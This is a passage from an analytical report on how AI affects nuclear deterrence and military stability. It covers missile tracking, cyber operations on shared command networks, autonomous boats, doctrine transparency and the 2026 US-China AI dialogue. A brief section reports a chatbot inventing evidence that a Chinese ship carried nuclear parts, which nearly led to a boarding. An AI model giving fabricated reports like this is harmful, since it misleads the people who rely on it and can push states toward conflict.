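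Shared faults make complete success much more likely but failure much worse. In the third row, about 80 launchers survive if the fault occurs, and in the last row all 200 do.

Shared faults also make the odds harder to know. An attacker could estimate the rate of separate failures by following launchers in peacetime and counting how often it lost track of one. But that record might not include a decoy that the defender was saving for war. A planner could honestly report 99 per cent success and still not know which row of the table applied.

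The defender's forces also share weaknesses. If every launcher hides under the same kind of netting, a new radar that can penetrate it exposes them all at once. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of force, since a method that finds launchers on lorries is unlikely to find submarines as well.

### Decoys and the limits of computing

Many countermeasures are cheap. In their joint interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, mentions netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and moving at night or under cloud, and Winter-Levy adds that driving launchers faster enlarges the area an attacker has to cover. Six hundred convincing decoys would raise the number of targets from 200 to 800, and at three warheads per target the attacker would need 2,400. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that scholars have vastly underestimated how hard mobile missiles are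 to track, because they implicitly assume that states will operate the missiles badly.

Edward Geist returned to the subject in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. In a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) gives two reasons why more sensors may not provide an attacker with a complete picture. One is that some of the data will be wrong, by accident or because the enemy planted it. To decide which data to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of the enemy's deceptions, but cannot derive it from the data, because any data that supports the theory could also be wrong.

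The other reason is computing time. Suppose a military has spotted 30 vehicles, each of which may be a launcher or a decoy. There are about a billion possible combinations, and each additional vehicle doubles that number. New data rules out some combinations but also gives the computer more to reconcile. In the worst case, the work grows faster than computing power realistically can, and a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

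Lin points out that the result holds only for the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and a nearly correct answer may need far less computing. This is a real weakness in the argument, since software routinely solves many problems that are intractable in theory. However, the defender can partly choose which case the attacker faces, and will try to make it a hard one. The defender also knows its own launchers better than the attacker does, so it can test its decoys against a simulated attack. Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the side that is hiding.

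AI specialists may also trust AI less than nuclear weapons specialists do. At a 2017 workshop for Geist and Lohn's report, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. A second group disagreed. It included a prominent expert on training one neural network to produce fakes that another cannot detect, and it thought states could fool most tracking software in a similar way.

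### Submarines

Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and submarines are getting quieter as the ocean gets noisier. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear-powered submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint evidence from several sources, such as sonar, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and wakes on the surface. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the main candidate technologies, including quantum sensors and sensors in space. He found that only one improves detection, and only gradually: using AI to process signals from passive sonar, which listens without making a sound. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

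Stefanick goes further and argues that new undersea technology will protect these submarines more than it threatens them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, in waters they can guard with aircraft, mines and attack submarines. They can install and maintain sensors there much more easily than the United States can. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in and need less protection.

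A navy may not use the countermeasures available to it in time. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War. Soviet boats were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters, and the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to adapt. Even so, the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal, because it would have had to find the land-based missiles too.

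Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, objects that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Defence is a losing investment if it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but a good one if the interceptor costs $100,000. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. If one country had a large lead, its rival would still pay the old prices for new missiles, while the leader could afford radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, other satellites that search the upper 200 metres of the sea with lasers, and underwater drones to follow whatever they find.

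Pimpale's figures suggest a smaller saving. He cites the accounts of two launch companies, where production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending and most of the rest is research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold cut would require production costs to fall by at least two-thirds as well. Pimpale expects some of that fall, because components are expensive partly due to research and administration too. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. Netting and decoys are already cheap, though, and a poorer rival can buy them without AI.

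His argument about timing is stronger. Stefanick's forecast covers about 20 years and assumes that the two sides' technology improves roughly in parallel. If one country quickly moved several years ahead, the other might not be able to respond before it became vulnerable.

### A tracker that nearly works

A disarming strike therefore looks very difficult for now, especially against submarines. But a tracking system can do harm without making such a strike possible. Geist and Lohn argue that a capability that nearly works might be even more dangerous than one that already does. In Schelling's model, the danger depends on how much each side thinks a surprise attack would achieve. A government knows the faults of its own mediocre tracker, but its rival has to guess how well the tracker works and will not want to underestimate it.

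The rival might respond by building more missiles, dispersing them early in a crisis or preparing to launch on warning, before any warhead has landed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that nuclear powers moving towards hair-trigger alert will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. False alarms would then be more dangerous, even if the warning system had not changed.

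Russia may already have reacted in this way. Geist and Lohn trace several of its weapons to fear of American tracking and missile defence. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and give up its large silo-based ones. It has since developed a new silo-based missile, Sarmat, which probably could not survive a first strike unless a special defence protected it or Russia launched it before it was hit. Russia has also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Russian leaders probably meant it as a last resort for retaliation, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

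The United States wants tracking systems that can find the mobile launchers of smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea, but China and Russia fear that the technology will later work against their launchers too. Even if Washington truthfully said it had no plans to attack Chinese missiles, Beijing would still have to consider what the system could do under another president.

Lieber and Press also see benefits. Better counterforce might discourage a weaker state from starting a war, and would limit the damage to the United States if one came. They conclude that cutting arsenals is becoming dangerous, since fewer weapons are easier to destroy. They also think an arms race is nearly inevitable, because conventional forces need the same sensors anyway. This seems right about sensors but is less convincing about policy, since a government can still choose how many weapons it places within a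 few minutes' flight of a rival's launchers.

### Cyber operations on shared networks

Some military networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A satellite that watches for nuclear missiles may also detect conventional ones, and a radio link may carry both routine messages and launch orders. Sharing saves money and lets forces work together. Lin quotes a US Air Force general responsible for nuclear integration who called in 2020 for "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces".

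Suppose that, in a war over an island, one side breaks into a satellite ground station to blind the other's anti-ship missiles. The station also handles warnings of nuclear attack. When the victim finds the intruder, it may not be able to tell whether the aim is espionage, an advantage in the sea battle or a nuclear first strike, because all three begin with getting in and staying hidden. If the victim assumes the worst and puts its nuclear forces on alert, the result is inadvertent escalation. Michael Horowitz doubts many of the claims about AI and nuclear risk, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* he accepts that command networks shared by conventional and nuclear forces could put nuclear systems at risk even in a purely conventional war.

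AI makes intrusion easier by finding flaws in software. According to Pimpale, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, demonstrated in 2026 that AI can discover vulnerabilities. But he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He expects attackers to confuse or delay such a system, or to reduce its owner's confidence in it. The same models help defenders find and fix flaws, and Winter-Levy thinks it is unclear which side will gain more.

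An attacker who is good at finding software flaws is still far from being able to control a nuclear network. Attackers can examine commercial software at leisure, but nuclear networks are secret and probably among the best protected that states have. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, and many of its functions have backups. Winter-Levy adds that an attacker could not rehearse on the real network, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge. Some of the equipment is also old or simple. Lawfare, an American publication on security law, points out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computers and that missiles can fly with 1950s technology.

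Cutting the network might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate. A cyberattack is more likely to delay retaliation, which would help the attacker only if the attacker could also find the other side's submarines and launchers.

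The more immediate risk is that AI will lead to more intrusions, and so to more chances of misreading one. AI may also make officers doubt what their screens show. An officer who suspects tampering might rightly dismiss a false alarm, but might equally refuse to believe that an alarm has been cancelled. Keeping nuclear networks separate from conventional ones would reduce both dangers, though it would cost money and be less convenient.

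### An order that a machine cannot follow

Patrols in disputed areas often work under an order that CNAS summarizes as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". The two halves conflict, and a captain has to balance them on the spot. To do so, the captain may consider things that radar mostly doesn't show, such as what the two governments said that week, how nervous the other crew seems, and what the other crew's leaders could accept without losing face.

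To give the same order to an autonomous boat, programmers have to turn it into rules or goals in advance. They might tell it to stay within 200 metres of an intruder, block its path and never fire first. These rules may work well for months, then fail when a fishing boat with broken steering drifts over the line, or when the intruder is carrying a foreign minister and should not be blocked. The programmers can add exceptions, but they cannot foresee every case. The rules can also be too cautious. If the boat always gives way at 50 metres, rival captains will learn to drive it out of the disputed waters by steering straight at it.

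By sending out such a boat, a government effectively ties its own hands, as CNAS puts it.

When CNAS wrote in 2021, even the most advanced systems could not interpret broad guidance. Language models can now do so, at least in words, and a boat that used one might respond sensibly to the fishing boat. It might not do so every time, since models in simulated nuclear crises often gave different answers to the same question. A navy could test its model against its own officers' judgement, but it has no reliable way to test how a foreign government would react.

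Armed forces value autonomy partly because it lets a craft carry on when jamming cuts its link to base. But a craft without that link cannot receive an order to stop. If two governments agreed a ceasefire, some of their machines might go on fighting for hours, and each side might suspect the other of cheating. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815 for a similar reason, because news of their countries' peace treaty had not yet crossed the Atlantic.

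### How states react to losing a drone

Governments have so far usually reacted mildly to the loss of uncrewed craft, which is encouraging. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Washington protested, and China returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States published video of the encounter and kept flying in the area.

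The most dangerous case came in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying they might kill 150 people, which would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. Both sides seem to have treated the absence of a crew as important.

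The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games with security professionals and found that teams that lost a drone retaliated less than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. War games cannot reproduce the pressure a president faces, but the results agree with the three real cases.

That comparison is for a single incident, and drones may cause more incidents. Governments send them where they would hesitate to send a pilot, and rivals are more willing to shoot them down. If a lost drone were a fifth as likely to lead to fighting as a lost crewed aircraft, but drones were lost ten times as often, the overall risk would double, though nobody has good figures for either number.

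In these cases, people also controlled the drones or had planned their routes, so nobody had to wonder whether a machine had started the confrontation, and nobody died. Future incidents may differ in both respects. An autonomous boat that drowned two foreign sailors would create a different situation, because the state deciding how to respond would have lost its own people. The drone's task also matters. A navy that found an uncrewed vehicle following one of its missile submarines might see it as preparation for a first strike, and the lack of a crew would do little to reassure it.

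### War at machine speed

Autonomous craft, cyber operations and faster targeting could together make a conventional war very fast. In 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, spoke of operating at "machine speed", meaning that one side's software would decide and act before the other side could respond. He also recognised the danger in this competition for speed, which underlies the idea of "hyperwar". CNAS quotes him asking what the United States should do if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

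The danger to nuclear stability comes from what governments might do in advance. A government that expects to lose a war in hours, or to lose its leaders in the first attack, may prepare to launch on warning and may also give field commanders the authority to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on intuition and less on careful judgement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the prospect that states might also delegate the launch decision itself to AI.

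Share trading offers an example of what can happen when programs interact very quickly. In May 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, and prices recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Stock exchanges can suspend trading in such cases, but two navies in disputed waters have no higher authority that could step in to halt an encounter.

Much of war would remain slow, though, because software does not make ships sail faster or speed the shipment of ammunition across an ocean. AI would most speed up air and missile defence, drone combat, jamming and cyberattack, so leaders might be most rushed in the first hours of a war, when they knew least. Horowitz also notes that nuclear plans already allow for conventional defeat and very little time, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

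He concludes that the effect depends mainly on how confident states are that they could retaliate. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can take its time over the next decision even after losing a fast battle. But if a government thinks its missiles could be destroyed within hours, it has a reason to automate its response, and a tracking program could lead it to do so even if the program is never used.

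## Transparency of doctrine: whether rivals know how AI will be used

A government deciding how far to automate its forces has to guess what its rival's machines will do. This is easier if the rival has described its doctrine, the principles and procedures its armed forces intend to follow. For military AI, doctrine covers who may switch a system on, what it may attack without human approval, what it does when it loses contact with its base, and who can stop it.

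A state can reveal its military AI capabilities without revealing its doctrine for using them. In August 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous craft within about two years to counter China's larger numbers. Beijing learned roughly what the United States planned to field, but little about when those craft would act on their own. China displayed new uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in September 2025. Foreign analysts could photograph them but could not learn their rules of engagement from the display.

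Explainability, the degree to which people can work out why a model gave a particular answer, also differs from transparency of doctrine. One navy might understand its boat's software perfectly but keep the boat's orders secret. Another might announce that its boats never fire without an officer's approval, although its engineers cannot fully explain how the boats recognise a ship. A rival would probably learn more from the second navy, since it mostly wants to know what the boats will do. But a navy that does not understand its software may sincerely promise something that the software then fails to do.

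### Accident or order

In the earlier example, an uncrewed boat rammed a patrol vessel and drowned two sailors, and the sailors' government wants to know whether somebody ordered it. If, before the collision, that government saw a 1 per cent chance that the rival would order a ramming that year and a 1 per cent chance that a boat would ram someone by accident, the two explanations are equally likely once a ramming has happened. The table shows how the answer changes with what the government believed beforehand.

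| What the injured government believed | Chance of an ordered ramming | Chance of an accidental one | Chance that this one was ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knew little about the rival's doctrine | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| The rival had credibly ordered its boats to keep clear | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| The rival seemed to be looking for a fight | 4% | 1% | 80% |
| It knew little about doctrine, but thought the boats very reliable | 1% | 0.1% | 91% |

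The last row suggests that better engineering alone may not solve the problem. More reliable boats have fewer accidents, but other countries are less likely to believe that the remaining ones are accidental. A navy that improves its boats therefore has more reason to explain to other countries what the boats are ordered to do.

A mistake in the spring of 2026 nearly caused a real incident of this sort. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about what the two countries had discussed on AI, relays the story from CNN. During the American conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the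 report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

If the troops had boarded, Beijing would have seen an American commander deliberately seize a Chinese ship. An American official could have truthfully explained afterwards that a chatbot had made up the evidence behind the order, but this would have sounded like an excuse, particularly if Beijing did not know that American analysts used chatbots in this way or what checks their work had to pass.

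Not knowing a rival's doctrine can also do harm before any incident. Suppose neither of two air forces knows whether the other's air defences would return fire automatically. If they would, a commander who waits for human approval may lose aircraft, so each air force has a reason to automate its own response. Each then sees the other's new system as proof that it was right to worry. Both might have preferred to keep a person in charge, and they could have learned this about each other from believable statements of doctrine.

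### What the three powers have published

The United States has published the most detailed rules. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions.

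A Chinese or Russian officer can learn a good deal about procedure from the directive, but less about what any particular weapon will do. The directive does not define "appropriate", because the right level of judgement differs between a missile defence battery and a loitering drone. It does not require a human in the loop. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the Pentagon has not published a list of the weapons that have passed it. The directive also excludes unarmed craft and cyber operations. Because it concerns weapons, it would not have covered the chatbot in the cargo ship affair.

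The AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 is harder to reconcile with the directive's caution. It calls for an "AI-first" force and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that don't quite do what people want. A foreign planner who reads both documents has to decide which better predicts how American officers will behave. The planner may also notice what the Pentagon did to its independent test office in 2025, which is evidence about American doctrine even though nobody intended it as a message.

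China has published more principles than procedures. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Beijing recognised that AI might deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts, and urged states not to seek absolute military advantage. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 added that weapons must remain under human control. Both papers are mostly about how states in general should behave. Neither explains which Chinese official approves an autonomous weapon or what that official must check, and China has no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09.

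Chinese writing for a domestic audience is more ambitious. The 2019 defence white paper described war as becoming "intelligentized", with AI used in everything from sensing to command, and the Communist Party has made intelligentization an official aim of military modernisation. This is compatible with the promise of human control, since a commander could keep the final decision in a heavily automated force, but foreigners can learn little from the promise about how much would be left to decide.

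Definitions can also make a commitment smaller than it appears. In UN talks in 2018, China supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them by a list of features that included being impossible to stop once started, which few commanders would want. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the definition, so the proposal left China free to build almost any autonomous weapon it was likely to want.

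Chinese academic journals are in some ways more candid than official papers. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of these experts doubted that China's armed forces could yet make good use of AI, citing poor military data, weak sensors and networks, and difficulties with testing. They also worried that untrustworthy systems might cause unwanted escalation. American critics of military AI say much the same about their own forces, which suggests that officers from the two countries would have shared concerns to discuss. The articles are weaker evidence of what China will do, because the experts who wrote them do not command forces, and some may be describing problems such as bad sensors in order to get funding to fix them.

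Russia has disclosed the least. It accepts in UN discussions that human control matters, but insists that each state should choose its own forms of control. A government can hold that position without ever describing its choice. Rivals also learn little from Russia's 2026 statement that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, because they cannot tell from it what the semi-automated parts of those forces would do if the people responsible for that judgement were dead.

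### Why promises are cheap

All of these texts meet the same objection: a government that meant to let its weapons act alone could publish them too. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks it equally likely that the United States is restrained, and will keep people in control, or unrestrained, and will not. A restrained government would publish a promise of human control 95 per cent of the time, and an unrestrained one, which also likes good publicity, 90 per cent of the time. After reading the promise, the analyst should put the chance of restraint at

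0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent,

which is hardly different from the 50 per cent before.

Now suppose the promise comes with a burden, such as letting foreign officers watch exercises in which operators approve each attack. Restrained governments accept 80 per cent of the time, because they have little to hide. Unrestrained ones accept only 20 per cent of the time, because they would have to maintain a second, false way of operating. If the government accepts, the chance that it is restrained rises to 80 per cent. Theorists call this a costly signal, though the total burden matters less than how much heavier it is for a dishonest state than for an honest one. If both could bear it equally easily, acceptance would not help rivals tell them apart.

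Refusing the visits is also a signal. In the same example, a government that refuses them has only a 20 per cent chance of being restrained, so an honest state that refuses out of ordinary military secrecy will look worse than it is. This may be a reason to start with measures that impose only a small burden. If most honest states can accept a measure, few will decline it and be wrongly suspected.

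For military AI, the more convincing signals are likely to be physical. A navy could keep a crew on any vessel that carries missiles, or keep fast-arriving weapons too far away to hit a rival's launchers, and the rival could observe either measure. The navy could also report accidents that nobody else had noticed. Because such a report would embarrass the navy, it would make the navy's next claim of an accident easier to believe.

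Statements that are easy to make still have some use. They give a government's officials a standard to follow and a rival something specific to complain about. They can also help states coordinate when they already want the same thing. For example, two navies that both want to avoid collisions need to agree whether their boats will turn left or right, and neither gains by lying about it. Such statements are hardest to trust when one side would gain from being believed and then breaking its word.

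### What inspectors cannot count

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases, and satellites could see silos and submarines. Software is not so easy to count. Two outwardly identical drones may carry different programs, only one of which waits for approval, and a technician can replace one program with the other in an update after the inspectors have left.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, describes two problems. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, because both use the same chips and much the same models, and a ship or aircraft equipped with AI may look just like one without it. An arms control treaty for missiles could begin with agreement on what a missile was and where the missiles were, but a treaty limiting military AI would struggle to establish what counts as military AI and where it is deployed.

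Cryptography might help a little. Before a patrol, a navy could give its rival a hash of the boat's program, a short code computed from the program that changes if anyone alters a single character. After a collision, the navy could show the program to a neutral inspector, who would recompute the hash and check that it matched the one the rival had been given. The rival would never have to see the program. But the inspector could not be sure that the boat had been running that version, and few navies would hand over a weapon's software to anyone during a crisis.

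A better reply to Kahl's problem is to verify what a system does rather than what is inside it. A rival can measure whether a boat stays half a mile away, even if it cannot tell whether an algorithm or a helmsman is steering. It can also check whether patrols stay within their areas, whether aircraft stop at a border, and whether boats turn for home when they lose their radio link. This approach works well for encounters in the open, where the other side can observe them, but badly for decision-support systems and nuclear warning, where all the important behaviour happens inside a building.

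### Reasons for keeping quiet

Openness about doctrine can expose weaknesses. Rival captains can drive off a boat that they know will give way. If a navy announces that its boats return to port when jammed, rivals know to buy jammers. A description of how a warning system filters out false alarms could help an enemy disguise a real attack as one.

A government can be usefully open while keeping some things secret. For example, it can explain who may authorise an attack and how to contact that person without revealing what a sensor can detect. Some rules also become harder to exploit when they bind both sides. If both sides have agreed that crewed ships will stay half a mile from uncrewed ones, a captain who steers straight at an uncrewed boat is visibly breaking the agreement. No such solution exists for the filters in a warning system, so it is probably right to keep those secret.

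Ambiguity may also deter. An enemy who does not know whether a drone swarm can keep attacking after it is jammed must prepare for the possibility, and may decide not to attack at all. Governments have used such ambiguity for decades. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and has long left unclear exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan.

But those ambiguities concern a government's choices. Uncertainty about whether the government controls its own weapons is different, because a threat deters only if the enemy expects to be safe as long as it holds back, and a drone that may attack by mistake gives the enemy less reason to hold back. Some strategists would answer that a shared fear of losing control can be useful, as Schelling thought in the Berlin crisis. That argument assumes that both leaders can see the danger growing in time to retreat, which is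 doubtful when neither knows what the other's software will do.

Secrecy can even defeat the purpose of a deterrent. A machine that guarantees retaliation can discourage an attack only if the attacker knows about it, yet the Soviet Union did not announce Dead Hand. If it had, American leaders would also have learned that a fault in the machine might one day start a war. They might have decided not to attack Soviet command posts, or they might have looked for ways to disable the machine first, so it is unclear whether an announcement would have made the Cold War safer.

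Transparency is least helpful when the truth is alarming. A state that could find its rival's mobile missiles would not calm anybody by explaining how it planned to use the information. Transparency is therefore most likely to stabilise when neither side intends what the other fears and both can describe their intentions without giving away a military advantage. Accidents involving drones and uncrewed boats often meet these conditions, but counterforce mostly does not.

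### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Lonergan uses the term confidence-building measures for voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. These steps are meant to reduce tension and the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation, and they do not limit how many weapons a state has. The most encouraging precedent for autonomous craft is a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on how warships should behave.

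American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea in the 1960s, steering across each other's bows, pointing guns and flying low over decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships shadowing one another to stay far enough apart to avoid the risk of collision, and to signal their manoeuvres. It barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. The navies also promised to warn of dangerous exercises in advance, report incidents through their attachés, and meet every year to review complaints.

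Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, described the agreement in 1985 as "a quiet success". Serious incidents became rarer, and the annual meetings continued through some very bad years between Washington and Moscow. Several features seem to have helped. Naval officers ran the meetings, largely out of public view, and both navies wanted to prevent deaths and damage to their ships. Neither side needed inspectors, because the crew of the other ship witnessed every violation. The agreement also didn't try to limit the size of the fleets or settle the disputes that had brought them into contact.

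The rules could not stop a government that wanted an incident. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. Even then the rules had some value. When ships normally keep their distance, a ramming is more clearly a deliberate message, and the state that receives it can respond to it as one.

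The Center for a New American Security's 2021 report on AI proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Some of the 1972 rules would carry over easily. For example, software can keep a fixed distance more consistently than a captain who is irritated or too proud to give way. A ban on simulated attacks is harder, because the software would have to identify which of its movements look threatening to a human crew. The agreement would also need new rules, such as what a craft does after losing its link, how others can recognise that it has no crew, and whom they should call if it behaves unsafely.

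Crisis communication channels also depend on both sides being willing to use them. The United States and China have had an agreement on maritime safety talks since 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and its defence minister declined an American request to speak when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. American officials tend to see a crisis line as a safety device that should work best when relations are worst. Chinese officials have often treated contact as something a rival earns by behaving well, and some worry that a safety net would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. That worry has some basis, but refusing contact leaves both sides guessing during a crisis.

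A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Moscow in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used for ordering a nuclear strike. The rocket flew away from Russia, and the alarm passed.

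### The American-Chinese dialogue of 2026

Unofficial talks continued when the two governments were barely discussing the subject. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together former officials, retired officers and scholars since 2019. In such "track II" diplomacy, participants can explore ideas without committing their governments. One modest result is the glossary that the two institutions produced. A promise of human control is worth little if the Chinese and English versions mean different things, and participants can settle such differences without anybody's permission, though they cannot decide what either military will do. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a track II dialogue on AI and national security to discuss the prospects for renewed official talks.

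The American and Chinese governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials as saying that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a fair reason to say little in the talks.

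On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparent". *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (Qin, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within the mechanism for trade talks. Neither government linked the proposal to the cargo ship, although Huxiu notes that CNN had published its story two days before the meeting.

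The leaders approved the plan when Xi visited Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side, and they are nearly identical. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts also provide for "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, which the American text calls SI incidents and the Chinese text calls AI incidents.

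Neither text defines an incident. The term might cover a drone that strays over a border, an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's servers, or a stolen model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That sounds more like a notice about a runaway commercial system than a call about a collision at sea. Huxiu reports that the sides also disagree over who decides that a threat is serious enough. If each side sets its own threshold, silence from the other could mean that nothing happened or that it judged an incident too minor to mention.

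Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue among the eight outcomes, then reports "in addition" that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The announcement did not mention AI when describing the memorandum, or the militaries when describing the dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, an analyst in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

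According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected officials to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Only the exchange on human judgement bears directly on military doctrine. Testing commercial models before release is useful, but it would not show either side how the other's navy programs its boats.

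Trump and Xi met on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI and described it in two ways. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

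These promises differ greatly in scope. A commitment about every military decision would cover an air defence battery in automatic mode and a drone that picks its own target after losing its link. A commitment about major operations would cover neither, because a single engagement, such as a shot from a patrol boat, becomes a major operation only if the other side responds. Both versions go further than the 2024 statement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", and Bessent is the only source for the account. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

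Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate dialogue session in November, so the public knows the planned agenda and Bessent's summary of the leaders' meeting, but not what officials discussed. No public report mentions officers from either military taking part in the talks. The known participants came from the Treasury and China's trade team. The two governments may have chosen well, since those officials were meeting regularly and the generals were not, and a trade channel might survive a quarrel over Taiwan that would close a military one.

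Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they do not restrict anyone's technology and cannot be enforced or verified. They could still be worthwhile as confidence-building measures, but the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked because naval officers negotiated it, ran it and recognised each other's tricks. If an uncrewed boat sinks a patrol vessel, a message through the channel may reach a finance ministry first, which will then have to find someone in the navy who can say whether anyone ordered the attack.

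## Compliance with international law: whether the use of AI in war is lawful

Whether anybody ordered an attack matters to lawyers as well as to rival governments, because the law binds states, armed groups and people, but not machines. Two bodies of law apply. The UN Charter governs when a state may use force. International humanitarian law governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict has begun, and it applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war.

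The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Many governments also claim a right to strike first if an attack is imminent. A program that predicts attacks from troop movements could lead governments to claim this right more often, because it would give them apparent evidence that outsiders cannot examine. Lawyers disagree about how far a state is excused if it strikes because it honestly but mistakenly believed an attack was coming.

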